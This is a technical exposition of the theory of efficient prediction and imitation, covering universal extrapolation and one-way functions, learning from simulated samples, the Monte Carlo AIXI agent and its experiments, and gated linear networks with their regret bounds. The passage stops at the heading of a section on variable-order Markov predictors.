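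However, the inverter works on typical outputs of the universal machine, and data from a particular source with a long description may be very rare among those outputs. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Hirahara and Nanashima credit Impagliazzo and Levin with the high-level ideas of universal extrapolation but note that the two gave no formal statements. The paper supplies a framework and a measure of when the method is fast.

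A string's computational depth is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under the time-bounded universal distribution, minus its Kolmogorov complexity. Depth is large if the string has a short description from which it takes very long to compute the string. Random strings are shallow because they have no short description, and simple repetitive strings are shallow because they can be computed quickly from their short descriptions. If one-way functions don't exist, the time needed to continue a string grows exponentially with its depth, but only polynomially with the other quantities involved.

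With high probability, a fast random process increases depth by at most a logarithmic amount, so it seldom produces deep strings. In a world without one-way functions, an efficient learner could therefore learn to imitate any fast source whose program came from a fast random process, such as one that drew a secret key at random. Impagliazzo used the name "Pessiland" for a world that has no one-way functions but where many problems are still hard on typical instances. He considered it the worst of the possible worlds, while Hirahara and Nanashima call it "a wonderland for machine learning".

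### The difficulty of measuring simplicity

Solomonoff prediction favours short programs, so one might try to predict quickly by finding the shortest fast program that fits the data. Liu and Pass connected the difficulty of this problem to cryptography. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average, meaning that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

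An inverter could find K^t(x) using a function that takes a length ℓ and a program, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. The inverter would be applied to (1, x), (2, x), (3, x) and so on, and the first success would give the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.

In the other direction, the output of a pseudorandom generator can be computed quickly from a short description, the seed plus the generator's code, while a random string almost never can. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that is only usually right might fail on exactly the generator's outputs, because they are rare among all strings. Liu and Pass therefore designed a generator whose outputs are spread so widely that the algorithm must be right on more than a tiny fraction of them.

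Fewer than one n-bit string in a million has a description 20 bits shorter than itself, so an algorithm that ignores its input and estimates the length of the shortest description as "about n bits" is almost always nearly right. According to Liu and Pass, any efficient algorithm that does even slightly better could break every one-way function.

### Distant history as advice

In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2026), Hirahara and Nanashima prove a version of Solomonoff's theorem for a predictor that runs in polynomial time. It covers every fast source, including those with deep programs that the 2023 result left out. As Goldberg and colleagues present it, the theorem assumes there is an efficient randomised algorithm that takes any n-bit string x and any time limit t, and returns a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). The algorithm must succeed with probability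 at least 2/3 on each string.

Suppose an unknown program of s bits prints m blocks of n bits each within t steps. At a random position, the predictor sees all the earlier blocks and samples the next one. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its distribution is within ε of the true one, which means that no event's probability differs by more than ε. The running time is polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the theorem requires a record of length

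m ≥ n² · s · ε^(−6) · δ^(−5),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With unlimited computing time, s · ε^(−2) · δ^(−1) blocks are enough. For single bits, a source of 1,000 bits, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the efficient predictor needs about 10^14 bits of data and the unlimited one about a million. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

The proof changes how the predictor uses its history. The obvious method conditions the time-bounded universal distribution on the entire past, which can take time exponential in s. Hirahara and Nanashima instead divide the sequence into long segments and treat the past in two ways:

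- The completed segments become advice. The universal machine can read them as an extra input while it runs, and they cost nothing to describe.
- The symbols so far in the current segment remain context. The predictor conditions on them, so it considers only runs of the machine that reproduce them.

The total depth of the sequence is at most proportional to s. Each segment accounts for only part of this depth, plus a term proportional to log t. With enough segments, the average depth of a segment given the advice is therefore about log t. The time to continue a segment is exponential in its depth, so it is polynomial in t.

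Each segment described separately can add about log t bits to the total KL divergence, so the segments must be long enough to spread this error over many symbols. In a simplified version of the proof for a fixed δ, a segment has about log t · ε^(−2) · δ^(−1) symbols. If t is a billion steps and ε and δ are 0.1, that is 30,000 symbols, and a 1,000-bit source needs about 33 segments. If the entire past were turned into advice, each symbol would be its own segment, and the bound would guarantee nothing because it would allow an error of about 30 bits on every symbol.

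The simplified predictor isn't practical, because its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. With an exponent of 10, predicting a source that runs for a billion steps would take 10^90 steps. The full proof keeps 1/δ out of the exponent, but it is much more complicated and its known bound requires more data.

A more basic reservation is that an algorithm that could estimate K^t as well as the theorem assumes would also break all one-way functions, so the encryption that protects private messages would no longer be secure. The theorem is still informative because it identifies measuring how compressible a string is as the obstacle. If efficient predictors could do this, Solomonoff's guarantee would carry over to them, except that they would need more data.

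### What samples alone can do

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the time-bounded mixture is easy to sample from, but it is hard to predict how a given sequence continues. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that the samples are still useful for a narrower task.

A learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and then sees the correct label. An unknown process generates the inputs within a known polynomial time limit, and each input may depend on earlier ones in complicated ways. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. The relevant measure of the class's size is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number exceeds some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels a small number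 "yes" and a larger one "no".

The learner never tries to predict the inputs. It works as follows:

1. Draw many samples from the time-bounded universal distribution, and take inputs from them.
2. List every way in which a rule in the class could label these inputs. For N inputs there are at most about N^d ways, even if the class is infinite.
3. Train one predictor on each labelling.
4. Face the real inputs, and choose among the predictors at random with weights that shrink after each mistake.

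One of the predictors agrees with the true rule on nearly all the inputs that the universal distribution tends to produce. The real process can make a given sequence more likely than the universal distribution does, but only by a factor of roughly K² · 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest fast program for the process. The disagreements on real inputs therefore grow by at most that factor. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

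d · log T + d · K² · 2^K.

The second term doesn't grow with T, but it is about 420 million even for a process with a 20-bit program and a class of VC dimension 1. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm that replaces this term with d · K, which is 20 in this example, but its running time is exponential in T.

This doesn't contradict the hardness of pseudorandom functions, because the learner's running time grows like T^d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, so it is fast only for classes with a small d. A class with one rule for each 128-bit key can have a VC dimension as high as 128.

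The guarantee also fails if the true rule lies outside the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that in that case no learner with finitely many samples can be sure of approaching the best rule in the class, even for thresholds and with samples from the exact process that generates the inputs. A learner that can sample continuations of the actual record avoids this problem. Given a subroutine that finds the best rule for any labelled data, the learner runs in polynomial time with regret of about √(dT(1 + D)), where D is the KL divergence of the simulated process from the real one. One-way functions make it infeasible to sample these continuations for the time-bounded universal distribution. They are easy to compute for some structured processes, such as linear systems with random noise.

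An imitator could use the sampling method for a yes-or-no habit that depends only on the current input, such as whether someone accepts a meeting of a given length. The theorem doesn't cover most behaviour, which depends on what came before and involves more than two options.

### Which assumptions the limits rest on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. The belief that they do exist rests on particular candidates that have resisted attack. Liu and Pass list factoring, discrete logarithms and problems about lattices. A large quantum computer could solve the first two.

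Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, isn't enough to break a one-way function. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps refutes the hypothesis but may still take far more than polynomial time, and the theorems above require only that no polynomial-time algorithm inverts the function. A 2^(o(n)) algorithm also wouldn't necessarily give a faster attack on a 128-bit key, because translating the attack into 3-SAT takes a variable for every step of the cipher's circuit, which makes n far larger than 128.

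Some encryption schemes thought to be secure have been broken. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. SIKE relied on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, so the attack doesn't apply to lattice problems.

The limits on prediction hold if even one candidate one-way function is secure, so breaking one candidate does not by itself remove them. Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is. In their October 2026 survey, Goldberg and colleagues still consider it implausible that no one-way functions exist. But the breaking of SIKE is a reason for caution about any particular candidate, since the main evidence for each is that attacks on it have failed.

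### Do the worst cases matter for people?

Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between these limits and the success of machine learning. The impossibility results apply to learners that must succeed on unrestricted circuits, and nobody claims such a guarantee for the methods in use. Narrower classes may well be easy to learn, though not all of them are. Even hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state drives the output, have a lower bound on the data they require, discussed below with variable-order models.

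People produce cryptographic data whenever they use software that encrypts or signs. An imitator can output random characters in place of encrypted text, and although the intended recipient can tell the difference, no fast observer without the key can. Digital signatures are harder to fake because anyone can check them against a public key. An imitator that has only observed a person signing messages can't sign a new one, which is a limit most people would want.

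Few people could compute a pseudorandom function in their heads, but ordinary behaviour can also be somewhat easier to produce than to predict. A crossword setter chooses an answer and then writes a clue for it. An imitator that composes its own puzzles can work in the same order, but one that takes over after the clue must solve it to give the answer. Practised solvers can do this, so finding the answer from the clue is far from cryptographically hard. People also infer one another's intentions from what they say and do, which suggests that the hidden causes of everyday behaviour can often be recovered.

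Hirahara and Nanashima's 2026 paper also gives a criterion that applies to individual sources and requires no cryptographic assumptions. It splits the record into short blocks, each described by a fast program that has all the earlier blocks available as advice. For constant levels of accuracy and confidence, an efficient predictor for the source exists exactly when the average total length of these descriptions is close to the source's entropy, apart from a logarithmic allowance per block. The source built on a pseudorandom function fails this criterion because the earlier blocks determine the key but no fast program can extract it, so the description of each new block must spell out that block's bits.

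Measurements can only partly settle whether a person passes this test. Zhang and colleagues measured a low loss for Llama 3 on Python tasks, which shows that fast predictors can exploit much of the regularity in such text. The remaining loss might come from real randomness in what people write or from patterns that take too much computation to find. A better predictor would show that some of this loss came from patterns, but if predictors stop improving, no fast test can establish that only randomness is left.

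## The Monte Carlo AIXI agent

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff prediction with planning to define AIXI, an ideal agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. No computer can run AIXI, but between 2009 and 2011 Veness and colleagues built a working approximation that predicts with context trees and plans by sampling possible futures. The same kind of predictor can imitate a person when used without the planner and the reward.

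### AIXI in one formula

At step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept x_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. AIXI looks m steps ahead and takes the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{x_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{x_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum, which is the prediction part, runs over every program q that would output the percepts x_1 to x_{t+m} if given the actions a_1 to a_{t+m}. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The sum is Solomonoff's prior with the actions as an extra input, so no algorithm can compute it.

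The alternating maxima and sums are the planning part. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts so far. With a computable model, this calculation is finite but far too long to carry out. Tic-tac-toe has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking nine moves ahead means checking about 10^47 futures.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may do better in any particular environment.

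### Context trees that respond to actions

Veness and colleagues replace the mixture over programs with context tree weighting. They write the history as a bit string of alternating actions and percepts. The trees use action bits as context but don't update their counts on them, so they learn how the environment responds to actions without predicting the actions themselves.

Each bit of the percept has its own tree, because a single tree would have to identify from the recent bits whether the next one belongs to the observation or the reward. Tree i conditions on the previous D + i − 1 bits, so every tree uses the same D bits of earlier history plus the earlier bits of the current percept. The mixture over all combinations of trees is a product of mixtures, one per bit, so it can still be computed exactly.

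In a version of the arcade game Pacman, the percept has 24 bits and D is 96. The agent visits about 2,600 nodes to update all 24 trees, however long it has been running.

### Planning by simulation

For planning, Veness and colleagues designed ρUCT, which extends a search method called UCT from known states to arbitrary histories. It repeats the following simulation until time runs out:

1. From the current history h, pick the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + C · √(log T(h)/T(ha)). V is the average reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and T counts visits. The second term favours actions with few visits, and untried actions come first.
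2. Draw a percept from the mixture, and update the mixture as if the percept had really occurred.
3. Repeat these two steps until the simulation reaches a history it has not visited before, then choose random actions up to the horizon of m steps.
4. Update the averages for every history along the way, and restore the context trees to their earlier state.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Because step 2 updates the mixture, an action's average can reflect the value of the information the action provides. But the average includes only benefits that arrive within the horizon, which was 2 to 12 steps in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore also made the agent take random actions during training, at a rate that fell over time.

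### The experiments

The agent started each task without knowing the rules. In Tiger, it must open one of two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can listen for the tiger first, but listening carries a penalty and what it hears may be wrong. In Extended Tiger, it must also stand up before opening a door, and it can hear the tiger only while sitting.

The table shows what the agent needed to perform optimally or nearly so on an eight-core workstation. The scores are average rewards per step over 5,000 steps without random exploration. The last column is for an agent that uses a simpler planner instead of ρUCT. This planner tries each first action and then acts at random.

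| Task | Training steps | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Score | Score with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
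| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This earns 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against the opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056.

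The simpler planner did almost as well on most tasks, so accurate prediction mattered more than deep planning. Extended Tiger was the exception because it requires several actions in the right order, and random continuations often open the wrong door.

The agent matched or beat two rival methods on all eight tasks. U-Tree, which divides histories into states using statistical tests, was so slow that it completed only 50,000 steps in two days of training. Active-LZ, which is based on Lempel–Ziv compression, couldn't be run on tic-tac-toe because it has to list every possible percept at each step. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) used an earlier version of the agent with a single tree for all percept bits. That version played rock-paper-scissors optimally within 1 million steps, while Active-LZ still wasn't playing optimally after 100 million.

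Pacman was the hardest test, with about 10^60 possible states and only partial information about the maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. That is unsurprising, since its 96 bits of context covered fewer than four moves and it searched only four moves ahead. It also never learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, although Veness and colleagues list no reward for catching them.

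### Why it did not scale

Veness and colleagues give two main limitations. The agent does badly if no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and it needs a prohibitive amount of experience if the right tree is large. They thought it couldn't handle real-world images or audio. The agent took five million steps on a three-card game, which suggests that the experience needed grows quickly when it has to learn separate probabilities for each context.

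The other limitation is exploration. Planning far enough ahead to tell when exploring is worthwhile would take too much computation, so the agent relies on random actions instead. This was enough for small games, but random actions are a poor way to find a long sequence of steps that is rewarded only at the end.

### What the theorems guarantee

If trees within the depth limit describe the environment, the total error of context tree weighting still grows at most logarithmically, whatever actions the agent takes. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the search's estimates converge to the true values under the model it uses. If that model is exact, the agent then acts optimally up to its horizon.

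Together, these results bound the errors in predicted reward. Let H be the horizon, r the largest reward, and B the limit on the trees' total regret. For any fixed policy, the squared errors in its predicted total reward add up to at most 2H³r²B. The squared error at one step can't exceed H²r², so any predictions would satisfy the bound for the first 2HB steps, which is 12,000 steps when H = 12 and B = 500.

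Veness and colleagues also prove that the average reward can approach the best possible one, but under stronger assumptions. The environment must have a fixed memory length and unchanging rules, it must never allow an irreversible mistake, and the agent must plan to the end of its life. The proof covers only a countable class of models, whereas context trees average over a continuum of probabilities. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for their agent is therefore not completely rigorous.

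None of this guarantees good actions when the environment lies outside the class. A planner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick actions whose reward the model overestimates.

AIXI may never behave optimally, even if its class of environments contains the true one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows this with a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent therefore keeps to the policy and never sees evidence that the belief is false. Its predictions may be excellent for the actions it takes but badly wrong for all the others. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) is therefore too strong in stating that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with positive prior weight.

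### Adding logical features and new models

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, such as whether the infection rate has passed a threshold. The mixture is still computed exactly, and each prediction still takes time proportional to the tree's depth.

In one test, the agent could vaccinate or quarantine groups of people during a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. A selection procedure narrowed 1,489 candidate questions to those that helped predict reward. The agent learned to end epidemics early, mostly by quarantine when vaccines were weak and by vaccination when they were strong. Its results did not improve when a random forest, a standard method, chose the questions.

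The agent never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice was a waste. The candidate questions contained too little information about past vaccinations for any tree in the class to represent the rule. The mixture's guarantee applies only to the questions that survive selection, so it does not limit the error caused by leaving out an important one.

In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a person supply new models while the agent is running. A new model starts with the weight it would have if its past losses had equalled the mixture's, so being added late doesn't put it at a disadvantage. In the experiments, the agent replaced its lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps. It recovered from poor early models faster than a version in which new models inherited the old weights.

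Yang-Zhao and colleagues' theorem compares the agent's predicted rewards with those of a sequence of the supplied models. The total squared error grows at most in proportion to k log N, where k is the number of times the sequence switches models and N is the number of models supplied. But the theorem averages over histories that this sequence itself generates, so it doesn't cover a world that none of the models describes. In the experiments, a program took the place of the human expert, supplying the questions and gradually increasing the share of useful ones. They admit that their method places "a huge burden of learning" on the expert.

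### Predicting reward directly

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove both the model of the environment and the search. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove that AIQI eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour if its model class contains the true distribution of those rewards and the agent keeps exploring at a small fixed rate.

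A version with context trees did better than the 2010 agent on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, three of the original tasks, when computing time was limited. The older agent can reach optimal play, but only with orders of magnitude more computation. All three tasks are small, so the comparison doesn't show that either agent works on larger problems.

AIQI can also misjudge an action when it learns from someone else's record. Kim and Lee give an example where a sequence of correct actions earns a large reward, but the person who produced the record usually makes a mistake partway through. AIQI learns that the correct first action tends to lead to no reward, so it avoids that action, even though it could have completed the sequence itself.

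### What remains for imitation

Swapping the roles of actions and percepts is enough to turn the context trees into a model of a demonstrator. Observation bits become part of the context without changing any counts, and the trees predict the demonstrator's action one bit at a time. The imitator samples its own action from these predictions and needs no reward, horizon or exploration.

Prediction is also much easier for an imitator. To choose a Pacman move with 500 simulations of four steps, the agent samples about 48,000 percept bits. An imitator predicts only the two bits of the action and does not have to model the maze or the ghosts. If a tree with 100 leaves describes each of these two bits, the bound for context tree weighting limits the total regret over a million moves to about 1,900 bits. This holds however complicated the environment is, because the environment supplies only the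 context.

Veness and colleagues trained a context tree predictor within their agent on the actions that ρUCT chose, then used its forecasts in place of random actions in step 3 of the simulation. This significantly improved performance on the cheese maze, and results were similar on the other tasks they tried. Self-AIXI, a later variant of AIXI described in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, keeps a Bayes mixture over policies and weights each one by how well it predicts the agent's own actions. The same mixture would imitate a person if it were given that person's actions instead.

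An imitator of this kind doesn't select actions for their predicted reward, so it avoids the planner's tendency to exploit errors in the model. But it is still limited by its model class. A context of 96 bits holds only 12 characters of ordinary text. Questions about the history can cover earlier events, such as whether the demonstrator has already answered a message. As in the epidemic experiment, though, the trees can't learn a habit that depends on something the questions don't cover.

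## Gated linear networks

A gated linear network is a neural network in which every neuron outputs its own probability for the final outcome and learns from its own log loss. Veness, Lattimore and colleagues introduced the architecture in *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017). Most deep networks learn by backpropagation, which passes the output error back through the layers to adjust every weight. A gated linear network doesn't need backpropagation, so the standard theory of online learning gives each neuron a regret bound.

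### Mixing in the PAQ compressors

The design of gated linear networks comes from PAQ, a family of data compressors that predict a file one bit at a time by combining the forecasts of many small models. Mahoney gives its history in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. PAQ1 (2001) used fixed weights for the models, and PAQ6 (2003) learned them from the file. PAQ7 (2005) began to mix log-odds instead of probabilities.

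The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 1/2, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. The PAQ7 mixer multiplies each model's log-odds by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum s back into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Mattern showed that this is a geometric mixture for a two-symbol alphabet, with gradient descent adjusting the weights.

The weights don't have to add up to 1. If two models each give a probability of 0.8, weights of 1/2 produce a forecast of 0.8, but weights of 1 produce 0.94. The higher figure is right if the models rely on independent evidence. A negative weight reverses a model's forecast.

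The proved guarantee for geometric mixing is much weaker than the one for fixed share. With eight models, ten changes of the best model and a million symbols, fixed share's limit is about 212 bits. If no model ever gives a symbol a probability below 1/1,024, the corresponding bound in *Linear and Geometric Mixtures* is about 17 million bits, which is worse than guessing every bit by coin flip. Geometric mixing still compressed better than Bayesian weights in Mattern's tests, so the bound is a poor guide to its usual performance.

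### How a neuron forecasts and learns

Each neuron in a gated linear network has several weight vectors. A rule called the gate, which does not change during learning, selects one of them based on side information (anything known before the outcome). In Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), *Gated Linear Networks*, the side information is a list of numbers treated as a point, and the selection depends on which side of each of a few randomly chosen planes the point falls on. Four planes give 16 combinations and so 16 weight vectors.

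Suppose a neuron forecasts whether someone will accept a meeting, and its gate checks whether the meeting starts before noon. This meeting does, so the neuron uses its morning weights, which are both 0.5. Its two inputs are acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.25.

1. The log-odds of the inputs are 2.197 and −1.099.
2. Their weighted sum is 0.549, so the neuron's forecast is 0.634.
3. The person accepts. The forecast was too low by 0.366.
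4. Each weight changes by the learning rate, say 0.1, times 0.366, times the input's log-odds. The first weight rises to 0.580 and the second falls to 0.460.

With the same inputs, the next morning forecast would be 0.684. The afternoon weights stay as they were.

Neurons in the next layer take these forecasts as inputs, along with a constant, and have their own gates. Turning a sum into a probability and then back into log-odds gives the same sum, so for fixed gate settings the whole network is a linear function of the first layer's log-odds. Without gates, a network of any depth would be equivalent to a single neuron.

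### Why each neuron has a regret bound

Let z be the list of input log-odds, w the active weights, q the forecast and x the outcome, 1 or 0. The log loss is ln(1 + e^(−w·z)) if x is 1 and ln(1 + e^(w·z)) if x is 0. In both cases, its gradient with respect to w is (q − x) · z, and its second derivative in any direction u is

q(1 − q) · (z·u)².

This is never negative, so the loss is convex in the active weights and never falls below its tangents. The loss at the current weights w therefore exceeds the loss at v, the best fixed weight vector in hindsight, by at most g·(w − v), where g is the gradient at w.

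A gradient step replaces w with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. This changes the squared distance to v by −2η · g·(w − v) + η²|g|². Rearranging gives

excess loss ≤ (decrease in squared distance)/(2η) + η|g|²/2.

Over n steps, the decreases add up to at most D², where D is the largest distance between two permitted weight vectors. If no gradient is longer than G, the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²n/2. Setting η to D/(G√n) makes this bound DG√n. Clipping weights that leave the permitted range can only bring them closer to v.

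Veness and colleagues use a learning rate that falls over time, so they don't need to know n in advance. They apply the argument separately to each weight vector and obtain a regret of at most

3 · b · K · ln(1/ε) · √(C · n)

for a neuron with K inputs and C weight vectors. The weights must lie between −b and b, and the input probabilities between ε and 1 − ε. For the neuron in the example, with b = 1, ε = 0.01 and a million steps, the limit is about 39,000 nats, or 0.056 bits per step. The comparison is with the best weights for each gate setting, which do at least as well as copying the best input.

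As with the aggregating algorithm, the inputs can come from predictors that are still learning. In the long run, each neuron therefore does nearly as well as the best neuron in the layer below, without backpropagation. However, the bound grows quickly with the size of the network. One of the 2017 experiments used neurons with 1,500 inputs, 64 weight vectors and weights of up to 200. With ε = 0.01, the bound doesn't guarantee that such a neuron will do better than coin flipping until the neuron has seen about 2 × 10^15 examples. Second-order methods reduce the bound's growth from √n to log n, but each update takes more computation.

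### Universality in the limit

Veness and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large network eventually learns almost any fixed rule that gives the probability of an outcome from the side information. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The side information at each step is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A Markov chain that settles into a stable distribution also works if the weight updates shrink over time.
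- Each neuron's average regret goes to zero, and its permitted weights allow it to copy any input and to shift its forecast up or down using the constant.
- The gates are varied enough that knowing the rule's average on each side of every gate determines the rule. Planes in every position and direction are sufficient if the side information has a probability density.

The proof compares a neuron's average forecast with the true average in each region that a gate defines. If the two averages differ in a region, a neuron in the next layer can reduce the loss by shifting the forecasts there. The total possible reduction is finite, so the differences must shrink to zero as layers are added. If the gates are varied enough, the forecasts can then converge only to the true rule.

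The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it does not determine how accurate the forecasts of a practical-sized network will be or how much data they require. In 2019 Veness and colleagues sketched an argument that a network with L layers should come within ε of the best forecasts it can learn locally after L/ε² steps, up to unknown factors, but they left precise bounds for other work. The theorem's conditions also exclude a demonstrator whose habits keep changing.

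The best forecasts a network can learn locally may be poor. Suppose a person answers colleagues on weekdays and family at weekends, and ignores all other messages. The four combinations of sender and day are equally common. If one gate checks only the sender and another only the day, each fact alone leaves the probability of an answer at 1/2. Every neuron then learns to forecast 1/2, so the next layer has no useful forecasts to combine. Veness and colleagues use a geometric version of this problem to show that local training may never find suitable weights even when they exist. A gate that checks both facts would solve the problem, but the designer has to provide it.

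### Experiments

The 2017 paper tested online classification on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Ten networks each learned to recognise one digit. Each network had two layers of 1,500 neurons and a single output neuron. After one pass through the data, accuracy on the test images was 98.3 percent, or 98.1 percent with the weights frozen during the test. Without a preprocessing step that straightens slanted digits, accuracy was 96.9 percent.

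Density modelling here means assigning a probability to a whole black-and-white image. Veness and colleagues used 784 networks, one per pixel, and each predicted its pixel from the earlier ones. The average loss was 79.0 nats per image after a single pass through the data, about 0.15 bits per pixel. This matched the best models of the time that gave exact probabilities, although those models made many passes. Part of the success came from gates designed for images, such as one that measures the distance to the nearest inked pixel.

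The 2019 paper tested resistance to forgetting on a sequence of eight tasks. Each task used the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. An ordinary network loses much of its skill on the first task while it learns the later ones. The comparison included elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects what a network learned on earlier tasks but has to be told when one task ends and the next begins. The gated linear network, which was not told this, learned and remembered better with one pass per task, but elastic weight consolidation did better with ten.

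Veness and colleagues attribute the result to the gates, which select different weight vectors for differently shuffled images, so learning a new task leaves most of the old weights unchanged. This protection depends on the tasks having inputs that select different weights. If the person being imitated starts to respond differently in the same situations, the gates select the same weights as before, and the new behaviour overwrites the old.

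*Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (2020) extends the method to numerical outcomes and uses it to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts. *Online Learning in Contextual Bandits using Gated Linear Networks* (2020) applies the method to choosing actions to earn rewards. Its algorithm uses the gates to count how often similar situations have come up, so that it can explore unfamiliar ones. An imitator could use such counts to decide when to ask its demonstrator for help.

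### Regret bounds for ordinary deep networks

The loss of an ordinary deep network is not convex in its weights, but it is nearly convex close to the initial weights if the network is wide enough, because small weight changes then affect the output almost linearly. Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, use this fact to compare an online learner with the best network whose weights lie near the starting point. Their comparison covers all the layers together, whereas the bound for gated linear networks compares each neuron only with other ways of weighting its inputs.

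To guarantee that the comparison class can fit any k well-separated examples, the theorem requires a width that grows with k^36, a factor of 10^36 for ten examples. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) gives a bound whose error term shrinks as width^(−1/4), so making that term ten times smaller takes a network 10,000 times as wide.

*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) instead bounds the number of mistakes when some network in the class labels every example correctly. If that bound is M and an adversary may also change some labels, the learner makes about √(MT) more mistakes over T steps than the best network in the class (its regret), up to logarithmic factors. With M = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the regret is roughly 32,000 mistakes.

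### Evidence from language

Most evidence on how well gated linear networks handle language comes from compressors. Veness and colleagues show that the mixing network in cmix, a descendant of PAQ, is a special case of their architecture. The table gives results from Mahoney's benchmark, last updated in March 2026, on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

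| Program | Main method | Bits per byte | Compression time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nncp 3.2 | Transformer | 0.853 | 2.8 days, with a graphics card |
| cmix 21 | PAQ-style mixing | 0.864 | 7.2 days |
| gmix 1 | PAQ-style mixing | 0.979 | 21 hours |

PAQ-style mixing can therefore come within about 1 percent of a transformer when both learn from the file as they compress it. But since 2016 cmix's inputs have included an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, which is trained by backpropagation. The version that added it made the compressed file 1 percent smaller and took about 50 percent longer. The benchmark also doesn't test either method on thousands of times more text, which is where large language models gain most of their advantage.

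The architecture may explain why gated linear networks haven't replaced transformers. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up learning features, meaning reusable internal descriptions of the input, to get fast online learning. A language model can learn that two words have similar meanings and apply what it has learned about one to the other. A gated linear network can do this only if its gates or input models already treat the words alike. Finer gates are an inefficient substitute, because each additional plane doubles the number of weight vectors. With 20 planes, a neuron would have about a million of them, and most would be trained on very little data.

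Recent work treats the networks as a possible part of a larger system. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) credits them with strong resistance to forgetting, but regards them as one potential component of an agent that keeps learning. (The "gated deep linear networks" in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) are a different model, which researchers use to analyse how ordinary networks learn.)

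Byron Knoll, who wrote cmix, released gmix in 2024 as an experimental base for language models. It turns learning off while generating text, because otherwise the output degrades into repetitive loops. An online imitator risks the same failure when its own actions enter the record it learns from. The regret bound doesn't prevent this, since a predictor that learns from its own repetitions can predict them with very low loss. The simplest precaution is to update the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose.

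## Variable-order Markov predictors on long human texts

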